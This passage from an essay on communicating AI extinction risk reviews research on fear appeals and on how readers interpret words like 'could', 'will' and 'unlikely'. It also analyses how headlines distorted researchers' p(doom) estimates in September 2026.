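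Even if the original effect is real, preferring a patriotic essay is very different from ignoring a warning. Which way readers respond may also depend on what the people around them approve of. In *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues pooled 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. They found a small to medium effect and signs of publication bias. If the effect is real, a reminder of death could increase support for AI safety in a community that already values it.

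The best evidence for the Seismic team's premise is in the fear-appeal data. When researchers measured outcomes on the same day, messages that used the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. A direct test based on the confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this difference. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat the two kinds of message as equally effective because the intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is statistically significant. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because the paper contains many comparisons and the messages differed in other ways. The messages that mentioned death still worked on average, and their effect was 0.35 when researchers measured outcomes more than two weeks later.

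The Seismic team's own examples also count against the premise, since people evidently do pay attention to some messages about death. The team's main example of public engagement is the surge in searches after a child, Adam Raine, died by suicide. Its messages about weapons of mass destruction also did moderately well.

#### Exponential growth

Something that doubles every year grows to 1,024 times its original size in ten years. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 in the first year and expects the same gain every year will predict 11. Experiments have found this kind of error since the 1970s. Schonger and Sele (2021), whom the Seismic team cites, found it even in highly educated people who knew about the bias.

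The team applies this to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly. Readers who underestimate compounding may well find its dates absurd. But that would make them doubt how soon a catastrophe could happen, not whether one could happen. A warning about extinction doesn't need a growth curve, and a writer who includes one can work out the numbers for the reader. Forecasts of mass unemployment often rely on rapid progress too, so the bias is a poor explanation for why job messages ranked first and extinction messages last.

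#### A link to the reader's own life

The team cites memory research for its third premise, which shows that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. But people can remember a warning without believing it.

A climate experiment tests the premise more directly. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or a control group. In four of the interventions, people imagined and wrote about a good or bad future with either themselves or a fictional character in it.

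Imagining oneself in a bad but preventable future raised intentions to act more than any other intervention tested. A version with a fictional character also raised them, but by less. Similarly, people became more willing to share climate news after writing about why it mattered to them or to people they knew.

So the third premise is partly right, because a personal link helps. But a writer can apparently create one, even to a future the reader has never experienced. The exercise did this by increasing fear, anger and perceived risk, and did not make climate change feel closer in time or place. This may only partly apply to AI, because writing about one's own future takes more effort than reading an advertisement, and people already know what floods and heatwaves look like.

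#### The exception for *The Day After*

The Seismic team names an exception to its argument. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, influenced public opinion and policy even though it dealt with death on an enormous scale. The team explains that nuclear war was close to people's experience, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

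That explanation preserves the third premise but conflicts with the first. If reminders of death make people reject a message, the film should have failed no matter how familiar its subject was. The appeal to memory also doesn't fit the film's American audience well. Everyone under 38 in 1983 had been born after the war, and most older Americans had never lived in a bombed city, so for many viewers the "experience" must have come from photographs and stories.

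Communicators can tell stories about AI too. Accounts of real incidents may already help readers imagine the danger, since participants in the August 2026 focus groups reacted with horror to the Hugging Face break-in. But a break-in resembles extinction much less than Hiroshima resembles nuclear war, so readers have to imagine more.

The few direct tests on AI don't show people turning away from the subject. Extinction headlines slightly raised belief that AI could cause existential harm, and Johanna's frightening article increased support for a pause more than the hopeful one did. Neither study measured whether people would have chosen to read the texts, so both could have missed that kind of avoidance.

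### Sharing a warning and acting on it

A frightening message may leave readers passive even if they don't turn away. In the 63-country climate experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, the "doom and gloom" text that stirred negative emotions increased sharing but reduced tree planting.

Participants needed only one decision to share, but had to check 480 numbers to earn all eight trees. The frightening text may have made that effort seem futile against such a large problem, which would fit the extended parallel process model. The length of the interventions probably doesn't fully explain the drop in planting, because some of them still reduced it after the researchers adjusted for time.

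The text also affected believers and doubters differently. It appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people who scored below about 65 out of 100 on belief in climate change, but it made even people who generally did not believe in climate change more willing to share.

This may matter more for AI than for climate. Average belief in the climate study was 85.7, so relatively few participants were doubters. In the mid-2026 poll of American voters, only 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The two questions can't be compared directly, but many readers of an AI warning will start out unconvinced. If they react as the climate doubters did, a frightening text could spread widely but reduce support for regulation among the people campaigners most need to persuade.

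Believing that an action works isn't always enough to make people act, either. In the American tournament, Sinclair and colleagues found that information about the impact of climate-friendly behaviour convinced people that the behaviour made a difference, but did not increase their intentions to act. Imagining oneself in a bad future increased intentions without increasing perceived impact. These results fit poorly with a model that makes efficacy the deciding factor, and suggest that a message needs to give people a reason to care as well as something useful to do.

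### When one reader can do little

People who fear AI extinction have no equivalent of the tetanus vaccine, which protects a person regardless of what others do. The proposed remedies are mostly laws, treaties or restraint by companies, and a single reader has almost no influence over any of them.

A writer can easily convince readers that they are able to act (self-efficacy), because almost anyone can sign a petition or call a politician. It is much harder to convince them that acting would work (response efficacy), since they can reasonably doubt that one call will change anything. A writer can appeal to *collective* efficacy, the belief that an action would work if many people took it, but each reader can still leave the calls to others.

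Only 13 of the 248 samples in the fear-appeal meta-analysis concerned the environment or society. Their average effect, 0.24, was close to the overall figure, though the confidence interval ran from near zero to 0.45. This is mildly encouraging for political messages. In the American climate experiment, the two best interventions raised intentions to take both individual action and collective action, such as donating and volunteering.

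Making the threat even larger probably won't make up for a weak response. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide, but the result gives a writer little reason to expect that "everyone could die" will motivate people more than "millions could die".

A doctor can cite trials showing how well a vaccine works, but nobody has comparable evidence that a particular AI law would prevent extinction. A writer who promises readers that a phone call will keep them safe is therefore making a claim without evidence. It is safer to claim only what the call can plausibly achieve, such as helping to pass a law that requires safety tests.

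### Adding a request to a frightening paragraph

Consider a short warning:

> Companies are racing to build AI systems more capable than any human, and nobody knows how to control them. Such a system could kill everyone on Earth, including you and the people you love.

It describes a severe threat and connects it to the reader, but gives the reader nothing to do. Now suppose the Senate is about to vote on a bill about such systems. The bill is invented for this example. The writer could add:

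> On 12 March the Senate votes on a bill that would require independent safety tests before companies release these systems. Call your senator's office before then and ask for a yes vote. The call takes two minutes. Last year the bill failed by three votes.

The request is for one specific act with a deadline. "Two minutes" supports self-efficacy, and "three votes" supports response efficacy by suggesting that a little pressure could change the result. In a real message, both details would have to be true.

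If the averages from the fear-appeal research carried over exactly, the warning alone would have an effect of d = 0.21, and the version with the request would have an effect of d = 0.43. A random reader of the warning alone would then score higher than a random person who saw a milder message or none 56% of the time. For the version with the request, the figure would be 62%. The call is also a one-time act, and such acts were associated with larger effects, but the two advantages can't simply be added because the same studies may account for both.

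The real gain would probably be smaller, because most of the research concerns health, where the recommended act usually protects the person who does it. A phone call only slightly changes the chance that a law passes, and the law only changes the chance of a catastrophe. The evidence therefore supports the modest prediction that more readers will intend to call than if the warning had stopped after its second sentence, but it provides very little basis for estimating how many will actually call.

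The request also doesn't help with readers who don't believe the threat, and the warning could make some of them less supportive of the bill. A proper test would therefore include a group that reads only the request. Most Americans already support independent safety standards, so the request might produce just as many calls without the warning.

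## What readers take "might", "could" and "will" to mean

The invented warning about the Senate bill included the sentence "Such a system could kill everyone on Earth." A writer who puts the chance at 2% can honestly write that, and so can one who puts it at 90%. Readers have to guess from the word "could" how likely the writer thinks it is.

"Could", "likely", "possible" and "not certain" are *verbal probabilities*, words or phrases that express a chance without a number. Teigen argues in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) that these phrases are vague about numbers but carry information that a number lacks. For example, a speaker's choice of phrase can hint at what they recommend or whether the outcome is welcome. People speak of a "risk" of losing money but a "hope" of winning it.

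Wording also suggests whether uncertainty lies in the speaker's mind ("I am uncertain") or in the world ("it is uncertain"). "Could" and "will" are closer to the second, so "AI could escape human control" sounds like a fact about AI, even though much of the uncertainty comes from what people don't know. The sentence can also mean only that AI would be able to escape, whether or not that is likely. In their headline experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately whether AI could cause a disaster and how likely one was.

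Familiar words can badly mislead readers about numbers. One health authority recommended calling any medical risk above 1% "high", but students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean a chance of about 40 to 50%. If a researcher who thinks AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction followed that standard and called the risk "high", many readers would take the estimate to be more than ten times larger than it is.

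### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tried to give such words fixed meanings. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out this scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
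| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Readers who know the scale can guess that an author who wrote only "likely" meant a chance below 90%, but most readers have never seen the scale. Other organisations also use different ranges. NATO's scale, for example, uses "unlikely" for chances from 10 to 40%.

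Printing the numbers next to the text doesn't solve the problem, because readers often ignore them, according to *Verbal Probabilities* by Wintle, Fraser and Wills. They tested four formats on 924 people, looking for one that would bring readers closer to the intended meaning.

People also use "likely" for outcomes that are typical, whatever their probability. *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025) describes a study in which participants saw a probability distribution for the cost of a highway. The cost had a 16% chance of falling in the middle band, between 100 and 110 million dollars, and 79% of participants called such a cost likely. Few said the same of costs in the upper or lower tail, though each tail also had a 16% chance and all three outcomes are unlikely on the IPCC scale.

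The same thing can happen with AI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's estimates for the arrival of superhuman AI centre on 2032, with a 10% chance for that year. A writer might naturally call 2032 "likely", but a reader who knew the IPCC scale would take that to mean a chance of at least 66%.

The IPCC guidance also limits when authors may use the scale. They must not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe the evidence and how far experts agree, without giving a probability. Many claims about AI takeover would probably fall under this rule, so a writer following it would not call the chance "fifty-fifty" only because nobody knows.

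Trained authors have trouble with the system too. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that the panel's Fifth Assessment Report applied it inconsistently. The scale omits "can", "could" and "possible", though the panel's reports use all three often. Juanchich and Sirota, in *How much will the sea level rise?*, put the average meaning of "possible" at 35 to 60%.

Ordinary speakers also rely on "can" when they talk about danger. In another study that Teigen describes, people explained why activities such as mountain climbing were risky. They always mentioned how bad the outcome would be, but mentioned its probability in at most about 15% of cases. Instead they said things like "you can fall and be killed".

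### Directionality

*Directionality* is whether a probability phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening. It is positive for "possible", "a chance" and "likely", and negative for "uncertain", "doubtful" and "unlikely". It doesn't depend on whether the event is good or bad, so "a high risk of death" has positive directionality.

When people are asked to complete the sentence "It is possible that oil prices will rise, because", they give reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. When the sentence instead begins "It is not quite certain that oil prices will rise, because", they give reasons against one, such as new oil fields.

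The direction of a phrase can conflict with the probability it conveys. Teigen told people about two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20 and another who said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told a different group that oil had reached $20 and asked who had been more right, two thirds chose the first forecaster, whose phrase pointed towards that outcome.

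Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, tested whether direction affects decisions by asking participants about a patient considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" of the treatment helping recommended it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help, although both phrases suggested a chance of about 30 to 35%. Among participants given only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

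The participants may still have been rational. A doctor who says "some possibility" usually wants the patient to consider the treatment, so the phrase is reasonable evidence of the doctor's opinion. Readers can draw the same kind of inference from warnings about AI. Two researchers may both put the chance of losing control at 10%, but if one writes "there is a chance" and the other "it is doubtful", readers will probably conclude that the two disagree about what to do, and may well be right.

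#### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Some of the best evidence on low probabilities comes from *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues. Its eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, compared the IPCC's word "unlikely" with positive phrases for similar chances. In one experiment, 481 British residents read several climate forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

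| Measure | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability inferred | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to a sea-level rise that no model predicted | 60% | 11% |

"Unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher chance but made people think about the event not happening. It also made the forecast seem more controversial, perhaps because speakers often use negative phrases to correct somebody who sounds too confident. Someone who raises an estimate from 30% to 60% will typically call the event "probable", while someone who lowers it from 90% to 60% will say it is "not certain".

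The effect on concern was less consistent. Participants in one experiment were about equally concerned whether the IPCC called three degrees of warming "unlikely" or "a small probability". In a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern. In earlier research, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was called "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability".

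Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for low-probability dangers, partly because they suggest more scientific agreement. This advice only partly applies to AI. A writer who thinks a 10% chance of catastrophe deserves attention has good reason to avoid "unlikely", since it makes readers think of the danger not happening. But AI experts disagree about the danger, so a phrase that suggests they agree could mislead readers unless the writer also states the disagreement.

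#### Several experts and several steps

Direction also affects how people combine statements. If two financial analysts both call a rise in share prices "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely". If both say it is "not completely certain", people think the chance is lower than either analyst suggested. Two verbal forecasts lead to more extreme estimates than two numerical ones, according to *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022).

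An article that quotes five researchers who each call an AI takeover "likely" may leave readers more convinced that one will happen than any of the five are. That extra confidence would be reasonable if each researcher had separate evidence, but much less so if they had all read the same papers.

Scenarios with several steps create a different problem. People sometimes judge that two "likely" events are more probable together than one of them is alone, which can't be true. Suppose an AI takeover requires four steps, and each has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened. A writer can fairly call every step likely, but the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If the writer doesn't mention this, readers may think the whole scenario is likely.

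### "Can" and "will" in predictions

Many predictions are about an amount, such as how far the sea will rise or how many jobs AI will replace. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, studied how people use "can" and "will" in such cases. In four experiments, participants saw how a product feature varied and wrote natural sentences about it using one of the two words.

In one example, a laptop battery lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants typically wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours (the minimum) or 2.5 hours (the middle of the range), but "can" last 3.5 hours (the maximum). They often added "at least" or "about" to "will", and "up to" to "can". The pattern was the same for good and bad outcomes.

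A fifth experiment tested what people understand by "will" and "can". They took "will" to mean that an outcome was certain or, more often, probable. They took "can" to mean that it was possible, but still thought it would probably happen. This is likely to cause misunderstanding, because speakers tend to use "can" for outcomes at the far end of the range, which are rare.

In similar studies, as few as 5 to 10% of the batteries lasted 3.5 hours, but people usually take "possible" to mean a chance of around 50%. Even one person's answers can show this gap. Participants in Juanchich and Sirota's research chose a sea-level rise that occurred in 10% of projections as an example of a "possible" one, then estimated that it had a 50% chance of happening.

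Speakers who say "The battery will last 1.5 hours" may mean "at least 1.5 hours", which is true of every battery. But "possible" still refers to an unlikely outcome when read this way, because only 5 to 10% of batteries last at least 3.5 hours.

Teigen's students once showed how flexible these words are. He described a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000, and asked them to complete "it is possible to win". Most wrote $1,000. When he then asked them to complete "it is almost impossible to win", they wrote $1,000 again.

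#### Later research on extremes

Later experiments found the same preference for extremes in climate forecasts. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, showed people projections of warming and sea-level rise. People used "can" for the highest values, however improbable, but believed that outcomes described with "can" were substantially likely. The results were similar in Norwegian and English, and for "could", "may" and "possible".

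In Juanchich and Sirota's four experiments, 59% of the verbal predictions named an extreme outcome. People's beliefs about climate change did not predict who made these extreme predictions, so exaggeration by people who care about the climate doesn't seem to be the cause. Adding numbers to the words made extreme choices less common for low and medium probabilities, but did not consistently correct people's estimates of how likely their chosen outcome was.

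Whether people give the highest or the lowest value as "possible" depends on the listener. They told somebody thinking of renting out a flat that the highest rent was possible, but most told somebody looking for a flat that the lowest was.

Words such as "possible" steer people towards extreme predictions, but people don't prefer extremes in general. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023), 114 British participants chose both the probability phrase and the outcome. Only 15% of the usable predictions named an extreme value, and most named the middle one. Participants overestimated the chance of the outcome they predicted even when it was in the middle.

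In further experiments in the same paper, people found predictions of the middle outcome more useful but predictions of extreme outcomes more interesting. This suggests why extremes might still be common in public discussion.

#### How far this applies to AI

The battery results apply most directly to AI claims that involve an amount. In "AI could replace 40% of workers", the writer may have taken 40% from the top of a range, while readers take it as a fairly probable outcome. Similarly, the date in "Superhuman AI could arrive by 2028" is often the earliest the writer takes seriously. Writers can prevent this misreading by also giving the middle of the range.

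"AI could kill everyone" also names an extreme outcome, because no death toll could be higher. Losing control of AI is closer to a yes-or-no event, so the battery results are less relevant to it. The finding that people treat outcomes that "can" or "could" happen as fairly probable still applies.

A test with real warning labels suggests that the choice between "can" and a plain statement may matter little in practice. In 2016 the European Union sought to strengthen the warning on snus, a moist tobacco that people place in the mouth, by removing "can" from "This tobacco product can damage your health". Nilsen, Friborg and colleagues (2018), in *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)*, tested both versions on Norwegians.

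In the first study, with 196 participants, people rated the risk from ten years of use higher when the label left out "can" (4.94 compared with 4.37 on a seven-point scale), but there was no clear difference for one year of use. The results did not support what Teigen and Filkuková's work implied, that "can" would make the damage seem worse but less likely. In the second study, with 423 participants, the two versions did equally well, though the study was too small to detect a modest effect. The new label read "damages" rather than "will damage", so it was not an exact test of "will".

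In the second study, when participants saw all the labels together, 73% said the most alarming was one that mentioned cancer. But people who had seen only that label did not rate the risk significantly higher than people who had seen the others. The Seismic team's message test also asked people to compare messages side by side, so its ranking could also fail to predict how people react to a message they see alone.

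### When readers think a writer is being polite

Speakers often soften bad news. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may say it is "possibly" malignant, and save "probably" for nearly certain cases. Patients know that doctors do this, so they often take "possibly" to mean "probably".

A patient can underestimate the danger by taking a polite "possibly" literally, or overestimate it by correcting for politeness when the doctor meant exactly "possibly".

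The same correction could affect warnings about AI. Suppose a scientist believes there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity and writes that it "possibly" will. Some readers may think the scientist means "probably" but doesn't want to cause alarm. The IPCC guidance also notes that readers may interpret probability words differently when the consequences are severe. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen found that people thought harmful side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than a product's intended benefits.

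However, a doctor has to look after the feelings of one frightened patient, while a campaign group issuing a public warning usually wants people to be alarmed. Readers who suspect that campaigners exaggerate may instead take "probably" to mean "possibly". The politeness effect seems more plausible when the speaker is a cautious academic, or the head of an AI company who has commercial reasons to play down the danger. Nobody in this research tested the politeness effect on AI warnings.

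Writers also hedge to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Readers may recognise that motive too, but they can infer little from it about whether the writer's real estimate is higher or lower.

People find a plain statement such as "Jack has two cars" more believable than "It is certain that Jack has two cars", according to Teigen (see Teigen and Juanchich, 2024). Mentioning certainty may suggest that somebody has disputed the claim. A writer who wants to state a prediction firmly probably gains nothing by changing "will" to "will certainly".

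### One claim in five wordings

The table compares five versions of a claim about AI. No experiment has tested these exact sentences, so the third column is extrapolated from the research on batteries, climate and medicine.

| Wording | What it asserts | What readers probably infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Humans will lose control of AI." | It is going to happen. | It is at least probable, and perhaps certain. |
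| "Humans could lose control of AI." | The chance is above zero. | The danger is real and fairly probable. |
| "Humans might lose control of AI." | The chance is above zero. | Much the same as "could". |
| "It is not certain that humans will lose control of AI." | The chance is below 100%. | Somebody has overstated the danger. |
| "Unless we change course, humans will lose control of AI." | It will happen if nothing changes. | It is probable, but a change would prevent it. |

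If a writer's estimate is 10%, "will" is misleading. "Could" and "might" are literally true, but readers may take them to mean closer to 50%. "It is not certain" is also true, but it is an odd way to describe a 10% chance. In one study, most people thought an oil forecaster who used a similar phrase had a probability above 50% in mind. In another, people translated "not certain" into probabilities ranging from 5% to 70%.

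For this estimate, "there is a small chance that humans will lose control of AI" would work better. When Juanchich and colleagues asked people what "a small probability" meant, the average answer was 15%. "Unlikely", or even "very unlikely", would also fit the IPCC scale, but these words would draw attention away from a risk the writer may think is far too high.

If the estimate is 50%, "could" and "might" are reasonable because many readers will infer roughly the right number. "Humans are about as likely as not to lose control of AI" is clearer, since people agree on what phrases for the middle of the probability scale mean. "Will" overstates the probability. "It is not certain" may suggest about the right probability, but it draws readers' attention to the reassuring outcome.

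If a writer thinks there is a 90% chance that humans will lose control of AI, "will" comes closest to that belief, but it leaves out the 10% chance that the writer is wrong. "Very likely" avoids this problem. "Could" and "might" understate the danger unless readers assume the writer is softening the claim to be polite. "It is not certain" would be the worst choice because, although true, it leads readers to think about how humans might stay in control when the writer expects them to fail.

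When a writer wants to convey both how likely an event is and that it may not happen, Teigen suggests combining phrases with opposite directions, such as "it is likely, but far from certain". That wording would suit an estimate of 70%, but not one of 90%, which isn't far from certain.

### Conditional and unconditional predictions

The fifth sentence, "Unless we change course, humans will lose control of AI", is a *conditional prediction*. It states what will happen if we don't change course, but not how likely we are to change course. Without the condition, "Humans will lose control of AI" also implies that nobody will prevent this.

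Whether the conditional version is misleading therefore depends on what the writer's 10%, 50% or 90% refers to. If it is the chance of losing control *assuming that nothing changes*, the sentence is as misleading as a plain "will". But if it is the overall chance, the sentence can be honest at all three levels. The overall chance is

$$P(L) = P(N)\,P(L \mid N) + P(C)\,P(L \mid C)$$

Here $L$ means that humans lose control, $N$ that nothing changes, and $C$ that humanity changes course. $P(L \mid N)$ is the chance that humans lose control if nothing changes.

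Suppose three writers all think humanity has a 95% chance of losing control if nothing changes, but only a 2% chance if it changes course. They disagree only about whether it will.

| Chance that nothing changes | Overall chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| 9% | 10% |
| 52% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% |

All three can write "unless we change course, humans will lose control of AI" and mean the same thing by it, but only the third could drop "unless we change course" without badly misrepresenting their view.

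Readers and journalists can easily overlook the "if" attached to a prediction. A University of Gothenburg (2026) presentation cites a survey in which about 60% of respondents in high-income countries thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction "if nothing is done" to limit it. The slides give this figure while introducing "doomers", who believe that collapse is inevitable. But the question can't identify doomers, because someone who expects governments to cut emissions could answer yes and still feel confident about the future.

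The estimates in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares were conditional too, because the question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who answered 50% might give a much lower overall figure if they expected governments to step in.

Conditions also vary in precision. The book Soares co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a condition in its title that people could recognise if it happened, at least once the book has explained what "it" is. "Unless we change course" is much vaguer, because a new law, a treaty or a voluntary promise by companies could each count as a change. Almost nothing could prove the prediction wrong, since the writer could credit the change if humans then stayed in control, or say that it hadn't been big enough if they didn't.

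A condition is useful to campaigners because "unless" suggests that the outcome is still open, whereas an unconditional "will" gives readers no reason to call a senator. But many readers will also infer that changing course would make them safe, which doesn't follow from the sentence. A writer who believes that the proposed law would only reduce the danger needs to say so.

The IPCC guidance can make conditional warnings clearer. It advises authors to judge the certainty of the cause and of the effect separately, and notes that the cause may be much less certain. A warning about AI written this way might read: "If companies build superhuman AI with today's methods, humans will very probably lose control of it. Companies are about as likely as not to do so in the next ten years." A reader can then accept one sentence and dispute the other.

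## Stating the chance of catastrophe as a number

A writer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% can write "10%" so that readers don't have to guess what "could" or "likely" means. Such figures are common enough in discussions of AI to have a name, *p(doom)*, which means a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

An estimated chance of catastrophe, or p(doom), means little until readers know who made it, what event and period it covers, and what assumptions it makes about laws and companies in the meantime. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Scribner reports estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10 to 20% from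 Geoffrey Hinton, without saying what period any of them covers.

The table compares five estimates that differ on all four points. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the estimate by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording of the 2023 survey.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Event | Deadline | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
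| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 to 25% | a catastrophic outcome | none reported | none reported |
| Buck Shlegeris | "maybe 20%" | misaligned AI kills or enslaves you, or wrecks normal life, for example through a major war | one year | none stated |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | median 5% | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years | none stated |
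| 272 experts, newer survey | 21.5% | catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | business continues on its current path |

Shlegeris's estimate of 20% and Hubinger's of 10% don't show which of them thinks extinction is more likely. Shlegeris's estimate includes wars that most people might survive, and it covers a period a tenth as long as Hubinger's.

### The warnings of September 2026

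On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked briefly after working at OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports Coxon's central claim that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, but Coxon gave no probability.

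Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals. He replied that Coxon was correct and gave a number for the risk. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he called the risk from existing models low and did not spell out how extinction would happen.

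Coxon's announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the count at 169 million by 13 September. US senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

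The post with 169 million views contained no figure, although paddo partly credits the number for the reaction, arguing that the resignation became a disclosure once a senior colleague endorsed it and gave a figure. Hinton had put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20% after leaving Google in 2023, and the reaction was much smaller. Lichtenberg's explanation, that the public had become more receptive by 2026, seems at least as good, since the Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier.

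### What the posts said and what readers took from them

Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound, so it is consistent with a belief of 90% as well as one of 11%. Most readers will probably assume he meant something just above 10%, because a person who believed 90% would normally say so. Maxwell's headline dropped "greater than", and the summary under it added "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's post did not contain.

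Other headlines changed other parts of the estimate. The page title of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, is "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". The word "admits" presents a personal opinion as a fact that Anthropic knew. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) put the number before "could", which literally means a more than 10% chance only that AI will be *able* to kill everyone. Hubinger's own wording also allows that reading, because "it" in his second sentence has no clear referent, but he almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill everyone.

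The worst example is the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. It combines a number from Hubinger with a date from Coxon and attributes both to Coxon, though neither man had said there was a 10% chance of AI killing us by 2030.

Wennerberg, who writes as an outsider to AI safety, thought Hubinger had announced a chance of extinction like "a fun little factoid", and wondered why people who believe such numbers aren't out of their minds with fear. This is only one reader's reaction, but it is plausible, because people are used to percentages in everyday forecasts, such as the chance of rain, and that can make the number sound casual.

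It is hard to judge from polls how the number affected public opinion. In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in September 2026, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance of this. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 17% were "almost certain" AI could wipe everyone out and 22% saw a very small risk or none. The two polls used different words, so the difference between 53% and two thirds may not mean that concern rose. Someone who accepted Hubinger's exact figure could also have called it either "moderate" or "small".

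### Turning ten years into one

How badly the 2030 headline distorted Hubinger's estimate depends on how the risk spreads over the decade. The simplest assumption is that the chance of extinction, $r$, is the same every year. Humanity then survives ten years with probability $(1-r)^{10}$. If the chance of extinction over the decade is 10%,

$$(1-r)^{10} = 0.9, \qquad r = 1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 0.0105$$

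or about 1% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but the shortcut fails for larger risks: 50% over ten years is 6.7% a year, not 5%.

The end of 2030 was about 4.3 years away when Hubinger posted. At a constant rate, the chance of extinction by then would be $1 - 0.9^{0.43}$, or 4.4%, so the headline's figure was more than twice as high.

A constant rate suits dangers that recur under the same conditions, such as lightning strikes. Hubinger's reasons suggest a risk that rises over time, because he thought existing models posed little risk and worried about what they might develop into. If the chance is 0.2% a year for the first five years, it must be about 1.9% a year for the next five to reach 10% overall. On those figures, the chance by the end of 2030 is below 1%, so the headline exaggerated it more than tenfold.

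The risk may be a single gamble rather than a repeated one. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that today's methods fail fatally on the first superhuman system and a 90% chance that they work. This is more like the covered coin than like lightning, because the answer is already fixed. All of the 10% falls in the year when that system arrives, so "1% a year" is wrong for every year. The error grows over longer periods, since a constant 1% a year adds up to about 65% over a century, while the risk from the single gamble stays at 10%.

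The choice of period also affects how large a danger feels. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that people were more favourable to seat belts when they read the chance of injury over a lifetime of driving rather than the tiny chance on a single trip. "1% a year" may well sound milder than "10% in ten years" for the same reason. A writer should normally keep the period the forecaster used.

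### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

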